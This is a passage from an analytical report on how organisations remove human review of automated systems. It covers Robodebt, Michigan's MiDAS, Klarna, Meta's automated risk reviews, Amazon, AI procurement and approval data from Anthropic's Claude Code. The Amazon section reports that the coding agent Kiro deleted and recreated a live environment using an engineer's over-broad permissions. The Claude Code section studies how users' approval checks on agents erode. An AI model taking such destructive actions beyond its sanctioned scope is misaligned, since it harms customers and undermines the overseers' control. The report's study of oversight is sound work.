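Budget pressure and the politics of welfare drove Robodebt. The government had made debt reduction a priority, and the social services minister, Scott Morrison, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote of the lengths to which public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". Talk of modernization made the plan sound respectable and may have made it easier to imagine a website doing an officer's work. Officials might also have taken the move to digital services so much for granted that nobody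 wrote it down. Even so, the pursuit of savings explains the number of cases and the lack of staff, which a general belief in digital government does not.

### The warnings and the consultants

The Department of Social Services (DSS) identified the legal problem before the scheme began. On November 7, 2014, its policy staff wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation" and that they couldn't see how anyone would defend the debts in court. On December 18, a DSS lawyer advised more cautiously that such debts might not be consistent with the law. The Department of Human Services also had a warning from its own internal analysis that month, which recorded that averaging increased debts by 13 percent, and inflated debts would make the savings in a budget estimate look larger.

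DSS sent DHS its objections on January 20, 2015. The next day Ryman drafted a reply and asked two colleagues, "Hand on heart time – any exposure?" One of them, Tenille Collins, answered that she didn't think so. According to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023), she had expressed reservations in 2014 about putting the proposal forward without testing.

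In February DHS told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. Morrison agreed that the two departments should work on this. But by early March the draft for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and said no legislation was needed. Ministers approved the plan on March 25.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading DSS officers while they prepared the Cabinet paper. It made the same finding against Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of DSS, for misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four people, including Morrison, and referred nobody for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

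Outside checks did little to stop the scheme. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system met legal requirements, and ministers then cited the report against critics. When tribunal members ruled that averaging income couldn't prove a debt, DHS recalculated the debt in that case but kept averaging other people's income. In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but DSS never had it finalized. Averaging as the sole basis for a debt ended in November 2019, after two people had gone to the Federal Court and the government's Solicitor-General had advised against it.

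DHS hired the consultancy PwC in 2017 to help repair Robodebt, which was already in trouble. Consultants had not persuaded the government to adopt the scheme. According to Crikey (2023), PwC was paid A$853,859 for a report it never delivered, and promised to repay the money after the Royal Commission drew attention to the matter. The firm had written a critical draft, but AAP News' *PwC's $1m review failed to question robodebt legality* reports that the department later found no evidence that anyone there had received it. PwC did give the minister a slide presentation. This expensive review, which left no report on file, comes close to the ceremonial inspection that Meyer and Rowan describe.

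### Refunds and settlements

The scheme did not reduce staffing as intended, because so many people needed help with the online system that DHS had to bring in many employees on short contracts. The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000.

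An initial class action settled for A$112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that had not been considered in that settlement, and lawyers successfully challenged the settlement. In June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a further A$548.5 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That amount includes A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each.

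In August, the company that funded the class action went to the appeals court over its own payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). In September, Parliament passed a law that protects the victims' payments from tax and income tests (OPAX, 2026, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*). The government expected victims to receive the money before the end of 2026 (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*).

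### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the MiDAS system in October 2013, at an estimated cost of $47 million to $52 million. Claimants later sued three suppliers, and the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled on the case in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Fast Enterprises provided the core software, SAS Institute had a contract for fraud detection software, and CSG Government Solutions helped manage the project.

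MiDAS compared what claimants and employers had reported and sent claimants a questionnaire when the records disagreed. If a claimant didn't reply in time, the system could treat the silence as fraud. It also spread wages evenly over several weeks, much as Robodebt did. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, records that the Detroit Free Press obtained suggest that the system also failed to import data properly, so it often accused people without all the information it needed.

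The system then issued repayment demands with penalties of up to four times the original amount. Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that the state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the system's conclusions. Human adjudicators had done this work before MiDAS, and the state laid off many of the agency's staff.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state re-examined some of these cases and found that the system had been wrong in 93 percent of them. If that rate held for every flagged case, there were nearly 50,000 false accusations, but the re-examined cases may not have been typical. Government Technology puts the number of false accusations at 20,000 or more.

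The state's Auditor General found that judges upheld the agency in only 8 percent of misrepresentation appeals, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The other 92 percent include cases that judges modified or sent back, so not all of those claimants had proved their innocence. Innocent people are also probably more likely to appeal. Still, two different methods gave very poor results.

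#### Why the state removed the adjudicators

Michigan had strong financial reasons to automate. Unemployment had reached 15.3 percent in the recession, the state cut $3 billion in spending from 2009 to 2011, and the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 (University of Michigan, 2024). In 2011 the state also passed laws restricting eligibility for benefits (Bridge Michigan, 2021). Within about a year of the system's launch, the agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million. Officials may not have planned this increase, but it gave them little reason to look for mistakes.

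Officials defended the system in August 2015 by saying that it saved money, streamlined the process and rooted out fraud, according to Michigan Public (2015). Streamlining is a modernization claim, but none of these arguments depends on automation being inevitable. Budget pressure is again the best-supported explanation, though it is less certain here than in Australia. The audits examined how well the system worked and the lawsuits concerned claimants' rights, so they provide less evidence of why officials bought the system.

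In the fall of 2015 the agency said that employees would start double-checking MiDAS's findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The state was still using MiDAS in 2021, so it did not have to give up the system to bring back human review.

#### The lawsuits

The main state case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, took years. A 2019 Michigan Supreme Court decision reduced the number of people who could claim, according to State of Michigan (2022). In July 2022 the court ruled that falsely accused claimants could seek money from the state, and in October the state agreed to pay $20 million, according to MIRS News.

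A judge gave final approval in January 2024, with payments to follow within weeks, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). More than 3,000 people share the money, according to *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, a notice from the claimants' lawyers, Pitt Law. The average share is less than $6,700 before legal fees. The federal case against the suppliers also named agency officials, and the appeals the Sixth Circuit decided in June 2023 included those of two officials.

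### The failures that get investigated

Inquiries are good at establishing who knew what, and when. The Royal Commission obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. Dated documents are especially valuable because memories change after a scandal. In 2025 two DSS officers testified that they had first thought the Robodebt proposal laughable, or so bad that they wanted to swear. They did not tell DHS this in 2014, and in November of that year a colleague wrote that "as a broad concept it sounded OK", before listing its problems.

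Inquiries, like the histories of earlier automation, have a selection bias, because governments hold them after failures. They can't show how often a savings target leads organizations to remove human review, or how often removing it turns out badly. Investigators also look for misconduct, so they are more likely to record a hidden legal warning than an assumption that everyone in the department shared.

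The kind of harm also affects how long a faulty system keeps running. Robodebt sent bills to hundreds of thousands of people, who complained to journalists and members of parliament. A system that slightly underpaid each of them without notice might have run for much longer.

Regular audits are less selective, since an auditor can visit an agency before anything has gone wrong. Michigan's auditors criticized the unemployment agency at least five times between 2011 and January 2017, according to the Associated Press (2017). *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that Australia consider a permanent body to monitor and audit automated decisions. It also recommends that people have a clear way to seek review of these decisions and that DHS's successor document the assumptions behind promised savings, but it does not recommend that an officer approve every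 debt. If such a body audited some systems at random, including ones nobody had complained about, it could find out how often agencies remove human checks without causing harm.

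## Company cases: removing review and bringing it back

Private companies seldom have to give their files to a royal commission, so the evidence on the payments company Klarna, the social media company Meta and Amazon comes mostly from their own announcements and from internal documents that journalists obtained. This evidence is enough to establish the order of most events, but it is weaker on why executives made each decision. The companies automated different work. Klarna replaced people who answered customers, Meta replaced people who approved product changes, and Amazon pushed its engineers to write code with AI.

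### Klarna

In February 2024, the Swedish buy-now-pay-later company Klarna announced that an AI assistant powered by OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer service chats. According to Klarna (2024), the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and would improve that year's profit by an estimated $40 million. Klarna also reported that customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11, were about as satisfied as with human agents, and made 25 percent fewer repeat inquiries.

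A rough calculation makes the figure of 700 plausible. If an agent works 160 hours a month, 700 agents work 112,000 hours, or just under three minutes for each of the 2.3 million chats. That is a reasonable time for simple questions, or for agents who handle several chats at once. The expected profit is about $57,000 per agent, so Klarna may have counted only what it would otherwise have paid people.

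Gizmodo reports that by 2024 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, was also boasting that AI had helped cut the workforce from 3,800 to 2,000 through "natural attrition", meaning Klarna did not replace people who left. But the company also used a "few thousand" outsourced agents, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Klarna's own headcount probably excludes them, so the smaller workforce and the work of 700 agents may be largely separate savings.

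Little of the lost work was human review. The agents mainly answered questions and solved problems themselves rather than examining a machine's output, though they did some checking, for example when a customer disputed a charge. Direct Selling News noted that customers could still choose a live agent after the assistant launched, so the remaining agents also offered a form of appeal against its answers. Klarna's figures cover chats and agents but don't count this checking separately.

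Other companies noticed Klarna's announcement. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, introducing a podcast with Siemiatkowski, wrote that every company it talked to now wanted "the Klarna customer support thing" (Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*). This looks like mimetic isomorphism, in which organizations copy one another when they are unsure what works, since the announcement covered only one month of results. But the companies' interest doesn't show that they bought such a product, and Sequoia has reason to overstate demand because it invests in technology.

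#### A partial return to people

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna was recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person, according to Fortune (2025). CX Dive reports that he said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and had led to "lower quality". This is unusually direct evidence that cost cutting was a motive, because the person responsible named it himself. But he said this afterward, and admitting to excessive thrift may be less embarrassing than admitting to having overestimated the technology.

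His admission seems to conflict with the 2024 satisfaction scores, but both could be accurate. The assistant probably handled the easier two thirds of the chats, so average satisfaction can stay steady while a minority of customers with complicated problems get worse help. One month is also a short time to detect that.

Klarna's return to human service was limited. The company tested what Siemiatkowski called "an Uber-type of setup", in which people log in and work remotely. He hoped these workers would eventually replace the outsourced agents. According to TechInformed, Klarna was still shrinking its workforce through attrition and hired new service agents only as freelancers. ITPro reports that Siemiatkowski also said at a London event that the change would not necessarily mean mass rehiring.

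Klarna has since expanded its use of AI. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said the assistant did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). A year later the company opened a waitlist for a personal assistant that finds and buys products for customers, according to Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026).

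Klarna reported in its results for the end of 2025 that headcount had fallen 49 percent in three years while revenue had grown 104 percent. Operating expenses had fallen only 8 percent, so the company saved far less than the cut in staff suggests. It made an adjusted operating profit of $21 million in the third quarter of 2026, but its shares closed at $13.63 on November 16, compared with $40 when it went public in September 2025, according to Dagens PS's *Klarna-chefen oroas inte av honungsfällorna* (2026). Neither the profit nor the share price is a good measure of how well Klarna treats customers with difficult complaints.

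### Meta

Meta's plan is a much clearer case of removing human review. Before launch, teams of reviewers used to check whether new features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp could violate users' privacy, harm minors or help spread misleading and toxic content. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reports, based on internal documents, that product teams could not send an update to billions of users until these reviewers approved it.

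Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of the assessments, and it stepped up the rollout in April and May 2025. A typical project would now go through these steps:

1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. An AI system gives an "instant decision" that identifies the risks and lists requirements for dealing with them.
3. The team itself verifies that it has met the requirements, and launches.

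Human review would no longer be the default, and the product team would decide when to ask for it. People would still review some projects, including those that involved new risks or where the team wanted more feedback. Meta would audit the automated decisions on projects that nobody had assessed, so in most cases an audit replaced approval before action.

Meta defended the plan by saying it automated only "low-risk decisions" and kept human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It also said it had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy program, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*. But the internal documents show that Meta was considering automated reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Both accounts can be true if most changes in those areas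 are trivial, such as moving a button in a parental control.

The plan therefore depends heavily on who sorts the trivial changes from the serious ones. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

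Suppose 30 of 1,000 changes carry a serious risk, and people review 100 of the 1,000, including 24 of the risky ones. The other six risky changes launch without review by anyone outside the team. That is worse than the old process only if the old reviewers, who had ten times as many changes to read, would have caught some of the six. Krieger's warning makes this seem likely, but confirming it would require a record of what the old reviewers caught.

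#### Speed, competition and the European exception

Cost cutting is a weaker explanation at Meta than at Klarna. Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told employees that the company wanted to "simplify decision-making" and was "empowering product teams". Allyn and Bond connect the plan to competition from companies such as TikTok, OpenAI and Snap, and nobody they quote mentions saving on reviewers' salaries. Meta could expect to need fewer reviewers eventually, but launching products faster was a sufficient reason for the plan.

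In the passages Allyn and Bond quote, Protti presented the plan as a decision to give product teams more authority. He also did not argue that automation was inevitable. Allyn and Bond see politics as a factor too, because the change followed the end of Meta's fact-checking program and Mark Zuckerberg's efforts to win President Trump's favor.

Meta had some evidence that its systems were good enough for a different task, content moderation, where it reported that language models were beginning to outperform people "for select policy areas." A moderator compares a post with a written rule, whereas a risk assessor has to imagine how people might misuse a feature that does not exist yet. AI may assess such risks well by now, but Meta chose the 90 percent figure in 2025.

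Meta said internally that its headquarters in Ireland would continue to make decisions about products and user data in the European Union, which has strict rules for online platforms. Meta could evidently treat two markets differently even though it had access to the same AI in both. US law had a weaker effect. Meta had to carry out privacy reviews under an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, according to current and former employees, but a requirement to review a product does not necessarily mean that a person must do it.

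The documents date from the rollout, so they are evidence of what Meta changed but not of what happened to its users. If the reviewers had been catching serious problems, more such problems should now be discovered after launch, and the increase should be smaller in Europe if people still review more of the products there.

### Amazon

At Amazon, engineers review each other's code changes before they reach the systems that customers use. Amazon also sells AI coding tools, so its own engineers' choice of tools affects its sales. In a November 2025 memo, Amazon told its engineers to use Kiro, its in-house coding tool, and said it did not plan to support additional tools from other companies (Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025)).

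Amazon wanted 80 percent of its developers to code with AI at least once a week, according to Telecomlive's *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding*, which cites the Financial Times. According to an internal document described by People Matters, Amazon expected most teams to release software three times as fast and at least 25 teams to increase output tenfold. Amazon also reportedly tracked how often employees used AI and considered this in personnel evaluations (Asia Business Daily's *Amazon Encourages Use of In-house AI Tool 'Kiro'*).

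These targets could weaken review without anyone deciding to remove it. If a team releases three times as many changes and its reviewers spend the same total hours on them, each change gets a third of the review time on average. Amazon could avoid this by giving reviewers better tools or more time, but an engineer whose evaluation depends partly on using AI has less reason to slow down and ask for either.

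#### The disputed outages

In December 2025 an Amazon tool that customers use to track their cloud spending failed in one region. According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, employees told the Financial Times that the AI coding agent Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Kiro normally needs approval from two people to push a change, but in this case it had the permissions of the engineer operating it, which were broader than they should have been.

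In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that an internal document at first named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting about the incidents. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and promised "controlled friction" for the most critical systems. The Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

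Amazon published two rebuttals, one about the December failure and one about the retail incidents.

| Point in dispute | What journalists reported | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the December failure | Kiro deleted and rebuilt an environment | An engineer's access was set up wrongly, which can happen with any tool |
| Size of the December failure | It lasted 13 hours | It was brief and extremely limited, and no customer inquired about it |
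| A second failure in the cloud business | An AI tool was involved | It did not happen |
| The retail incidents | AI-assisted changes were part of a trend | One involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer bad advice from an outdated wiki, and none involved AI-written code |
| Senior approval for AI-assisted changes | Amazon required it | Amazon introduced no such requirement |

The two sides disagree more about blame than about review. Both accounts of the December failure involve an engineer with too much access, and Amazon says it responded by increasing human review, making peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

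The dispute over senior approval is harder to resolve. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 important retail systems, during which engineers had to get two reviews and document a change before deploying it. If that rule covered all changes, whether or not engineers used AI to write them, Amazon could have tightened review and still truthfully deny having a special rule for AI. This would reconcile most of the reporting, but not the claim about junior engineers.

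#### Job cuts and later changes

Job cuts are a serious alternative explanation for the incidents. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and 16,000 more in January 2026. Several engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had led to more urgent incidents each day in their units, according to Briefly's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*. A team that has lost experienced people will check less and fix problems more slowly, even with excellent coding tools.

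Amazon's explanations for the cuts varied. In June, Andy Jassy had warned employees about AI and their jobs. When the October cuts came, he told investors they were about culture, but a memo to staff cited "transformative technology".

The pressure to use AI at Amazon has since eased a little. In May 2026, Amazon shut down an unofficial leaderboard of AI use after employees had been running AI agents on meaningless tasks to climb it (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). It also let staff use rival coding tools, while saying that 83 percent of engineers used Kiro (Futurism, *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi*).

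In October 2026 Amazon's engineering leaders revised their guidance. In the accompanying memo, published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), they strongly endorse the inevitability narrative. They are "certain" that AI will be at the center of software engineering, and they say engineers must embrace the change or "risk being left behind". But they also call measures of AI use "deeply flawed" and ask engineers to document where AI does not help them and tell their managers, describing such a result as "a finding, not a failing". Amazon kept the measures, which Terkowitz thinks still correlate well with useful output. Even so, leaders who are sure where the technology is going can evidently still invite objections to particular uses of it.

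Some engineers also have a technical argument for less human review. Marc Brooker, a senior engineer at Amazon's cloud business, told SE Radio (2026) that teams should write detailed specifications and use them to generate both code and tests. In property-based testing, for example, a team states a general rule, such as "a refund never exceeds the price paid", and a program tries to break it with many inputs. Such a test can try far more cases than a person could, so teams have less need to read every line. But if nobody writes a rule against refunding the same order twice, code that does this can still pass. People therefore have to do more of their checking when they write the specification.

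### Which links the companies document

None of the three companies provides good evidence for all three links in the causal claim.

| Company | Belief in inevitability | Effect on budgets, targets or purchases | Removal of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Inferred from the chief executive's enthusiasm for AI | Klarna documents the assistant and its savings, but the chief executive blames cost | Inferred, since most of the lost work was customer service |
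| Meta | Inferred, since managers spoke of speed | Internal documents show the 90 percent plan, but not that belief in inevitability led to it | Documented |
| Amazon | Documented in the 2026 memo, which came after the targets | Journalists document the targets, but their link to the belief is inferred | Inferred from pressure to release more, while Amazon documents added review |

The payments firm Block dismissed 4,000 people, nearly half its workforce, in February 2026 and attributed the cut to productivity gains from AI. Roytburg reports that its head, Jack Dorsey, said at the time that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. But Dorsey may have made this forecast mainly to justify the cut, and it is unclear how many of the 4,000 had jobs that involved reviewing work.

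### Removing a check without apparent harm

News coverage, like histories and inquiries, favors failures and reversals over quiet successes. Outages drew attention to Amazon, and journalists heard criticism of Meta's plan from current and former employees. Siemiatkowski's admission made Klarna a well-known example of a company that regretted automation, although its assistant later took over more work.

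Amazon has had an apparent success with AI-written changes. TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line* reports that the company used an AI tool to upgrade old applications, which cut the average time from 50 developer days to a few hours, and that nearly 80 percent of the AI-generated changes went out without further edits. The lack of edits could mean that most changes needed no review, or that hurried reviewers accepted them. Amazon could find out by planting a few known errors and counting how many the reviewers caught. Amazon kept the review, so the upgrades are not an example of a company doing without it.

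Meta's content moderation is a better candidate, because people did stop reviewing some posts. In 2025 the company said it was using language models to take posts out of human review when it was "highly confident" they broke no rules, so that reviewers could concentrate on posts more likely to be violations. Allyn and Bond report no harm from this change, but the evidence that it worked is mainly Meta's confidence in its own models.

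Meta could test that confidence cheaply by having people reread a random sample of the posts the models had cleared. If they read 3,000 and found no violations, Meta could be about 95 percent sure the true rate was below one in 1,000. That would still allow up to 1,000 violations per million cleared posts. Whether Meta could accept that number would depend on what the posts contained and how many violations its human reviewers used to miss in such posts.

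## How systems are bought and how review erodes in use

Meta and Amazon built much of the AI they used, but most organizations buy theirs. A buyer can decide in the purchase documents what happens to human review, before anyone has used the system. Even if the buyer keeps human review, the reviewers may stop paying attention once the system is running.

### The steps of a purchase

The hypothetical insurer's purchase would go through seven steps. At each one, employees can treat automatic payment as settled or keep a role for the examiners.

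| Step | Automation taken for granted | Human review still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Need | "We need an agent that settles claims automatically" | "We need to pay claims faster without making more mistakes" |
| Specification | The agent must pay 90 percent of claims without human contact | The agent must be able to hold any payment until an examiner releases it |
| Supplier demonstration | The supplier shows claims it has picked itself | The insurer supplies 200 old claims, including some that examiners corrected |
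| Business case | Six examiners' salaries count as savings | The figures also cover buying the agent and keeping all eight examiners |
| Contract | The supplier earns a fee for each claim paid without an examiner | The insurer can switch approval on at no charge and gets the agent's full logs |
| Acceptance test | The agent runs for a month without breaking down | The agent and the examiners decide the same claims separately, and someone compares their errors |
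| Renewal | The supplier reports how many claims the agent paid | An auditor reports how many it paid wrongly |

The assumption that automation is inevitable can enter a purchase most easily through the statement of need, because nobody has to support that statement with figures. Once the head of claims has asked for automatic settlement, the people scoring the bids compare suppliers with one another and not with the claims examiners.

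The insurer can then decide the examiners' future in the business case, before any test. Suppose the agent costs $700,000 a year and saves $500,000 of the adjusters' time. If all eight examiners stay, the insurer loses $200,000 a year. If six of them leave and each costs $80,000, it gains $280,000. The purchase makes financial sense only if examiners leave, so a board that approves it in effect approves their departure. The manager who later runs the acceptance test will know that the project loses money if the test shows the insurer still needs them.

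This calculation also omits the wrong payments that the examiners catch. If the six examiners would have stopped 500 a year, about one claim in 100, at an average of $600 each, removing the examiners costs $300,000 a year. The agent then loses money whether or not the examiners stay.

A wish to save money can cause this mistake on its own, as it did with Robodebt. A belief in inevitability would be easier to recognize in the options that the business case compares. An insurer that assumes every other insurer will soon automate may compare buying now with buying later, and never work out the cost of buying the agent and keeping the examiners.

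By the time the contract is up for renewal, the insurer may have no real choice but to stay with the supplier. If it left, it would have to recruit and train new examiners while claims piled up.

### What buyers and employees report

Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argued in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that US agencies buy machine learning systems much as they buy ordinary goods, even though designing one involves policy choices. When an agency doesn't examine those choices, the supplier makes them without the expert deliberation and public participation that administrative law normally requires. At the insurer, one such choice would be how uncertain the agent must be before it refers a claim to a person.

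Interviews with city employees support much of this argument. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities, mostly in technology departments, between December 2023 and June 2024. The researchers found participants through personal contacts, overrepresented large cities, and didn't interview vendors. They asked about the risks of AI in general, so the study contains only indirect evidence about the people who check a system's output.

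In a formal purchase, a committee scored written proposals and invited the best candidates to give a demonstration. Sales representatives had considerable influence on what employees knew about AI. One team bought a chatbot service without considering that it might give false answers, because inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. The cities' usual software reviews covered things like security and ease of use. Reviewers typically assumed that a program does what its makers intended, so they didn't ask how often it would be wrong.

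When a vendor kept a system behind a paywall, cities had to sign a contract before they could use it, so they could test it only when it was too late to change the terms. Once problems appeared, several employees regretted what they had negotiated. One contract limited the city to five support calls.

Many purchases skipped these steps. Employees could use free tools, pay for cheap ones with a city purchasing card, or adopt a contract that another government had already signed. Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI in these ways, although 19 interviews can't establish a proportion. Vendors also added AI features to software that cities already had under contract, and employees in several cities struggled to turn them off. The cities acquired these features without deciding to, whatever anyone there believed about the future of AI.

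Employees in other cities described many systems that they had rejected as too expensive, and one city stopped paying for the video service Zoom because of its AI notetaker. An official called Rebecca in the study turned down a vendor that treated basic performance information as proprietary. She could do this because her city required an AI review as part of any purchase. Elsewhere, reviewers could object to a purchase but could not stop it, and cities went ahead with many systems that fell short of their standards. The main difference was who had the authority to refuse a purchase, which is easier to change than people's beliefs about AI.

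After the purchase, vendors often provided no evaluation of how well the system worked. One city had to invent its own measures for a gunshot detection system. Seven of the 19 employees thought monitoring performance was the vendor's job. If a city leaves monitoring to a vendor that doesn't do it, the city will reach the renewal date without knowing the system's error rate.

#### Tools bought before anyone evaluates them

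In private companies, employees may be afraid to report that a purchase has failed. Vogel (2026), in *"The Wizard" of AI*, describes how her research team had to tell a senior vice president why engineers weren't using an AI coding tool. The chief technical officer had selected the tool several months earlier, and Vogel thinks it cost millions of dollars. Fewer than half of the company's roughly 13,000 engineers had tried it, and only a small fraction used it somewhat regularly. Engineers waited a long time for access, and the training was poor. Most importantly, only the most junior engineers thought the tool was useful, and experienced engineers compared its code to an intern's.

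During the three-week study, company leaders pressed the team to find benefits and looked for flaws in its methods. Vogel says her team protected the data but softened the language of its reports. The company introduced every tool the team evaluated, if it hadn't already, and she couldn't tell whether anyone acted on the warnings. She describes a workplace where people counted as either for or against AI and only one position was acceptable. This is close to discursive closure and would make it hard to argue for keeping a human check.

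In one of her examples, people who used an AI notetaker found mistakes in its meeting summaries, and correcting them took essentially all the time the tool had saved. If nobody checked the summaries, the company could hold the wrong person responsible for a task. A business case that counted the time saved but not the time spent on corrections would have shown a benefit that didn't exist.

Vogel's essay is one person's account of an unnamed company, and coding tools have become far better since. It is still good evidence that executives can buy a system without knowing whether it works. It is weaker evidence that the inevitability narrative influenced their decisions, because Vogel attributes those decisions to hype and fear. Executives can fear falling behind a competitor without thinking that automation is inevitable.

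The designers who described their managers' blind trust in AI took part in a similarly small study. *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* reports on workshops held with 15 designers in the United States, Canada and South Korea between May and July 2025, and on follow-up interviews with 14 of them. The participants discussed hypothetical situations, including one in which management orders employees to use AI. The researchers chose that situation because it had come up in earlier work, so the workshops can show how designers reason about such orders but not how common the orders are.

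A purchase can also remove a check that nobody had thought of as part of the system. In one of the 16 interviews for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, a participant from the legal profession described software that predicts whether a defendant will offend again. Probation officers and other experts used to give such opinions, and a defense lawyer could cross-examine them in court, which isn't possible with a score. A specification that covered only predictive accuracy would not account for this loss.

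### Approvals in usage records

For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, asked users by default to approve each action, such as running a command that deletes files. Its records therefore show how people treat an approval step that is still in place.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (continuous stretches of the agent's work), compared with 5 percent among people with around ten sessions.

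Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise agents, not necessarily stopped supervising them. In Baum and Laux's terms, they have replaced a gate with a switch. That is plausible, but the number of interruptions is a poor measure of how many mistakes users catch. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 percent supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17 percent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The records also cannot show whether anyone was watching when nobody interrupted.

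The study is also limited to one company's models, and its figures on experience come from a product that people use overwhelmingly for programming. An AI model classified the interruptions, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the underlying conversations by hand. People who reach 750 sessions are likely to be those who trusted the agent from the start, so the comparison may exaggerate how much individuals change.

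Better performance explains some of the shift. Among Anthropic's own employees, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But the very longest turns grew steadily, from under 25 minutes to over 45 within a few months, without a jump when a new model came out. One would expect such jumps if users had responded only to the models' abilities. Anthropic suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks also contributed.

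#### How much the approvals caught

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of the agent's requests to take an action. Most requests were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users weren't reading them. When the agent presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected it 39 percent of the time, so they were willing to object when they had something substantial to judge.

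An experiment gives better evidence of inattention. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work on a coding task. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer whose files were at risk.

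By these figures, a routine approval step can achieve little for the effort it takes. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the user catches 13.6 percent of those, the user stops one dangerous command for about every 7,350 requests. Reading that many takes about 20 hours at ten seconds each. In most weeks, a user who stops reading is using their time reasonably, but they may then approve a command that deletes a customer database.

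Many users had already reduced their review of the agent's actions. About half of command-line users had written a rule that approved certain commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Anthropic then made an automated check the default for individual and team plans, so the agent no longer asks for approval of each action. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

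This removal of human review fits the "good enough" explanation better than most of the company cases do. Anthropic compared errors before it changed the default, and the automated check blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. The company also has a commercial interest in fewer pauses. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes reviewing every command in long sessions as "the bottleneck", much as McKinsey describes human governance of agents.

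A software update can therefore remove an approval step without going through any of the seven purchasing steps. Administrators can choose a different setting, but only if they notice the change and someone is responsible for deciding. A buyer could prevent this with a contract that forbids the supplier from changing approval settings without written consent.

### The argument that agents weaken their overseers

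*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the design of today's agents damages the abilities people need to supervise them, and that careless users are not the main problem.

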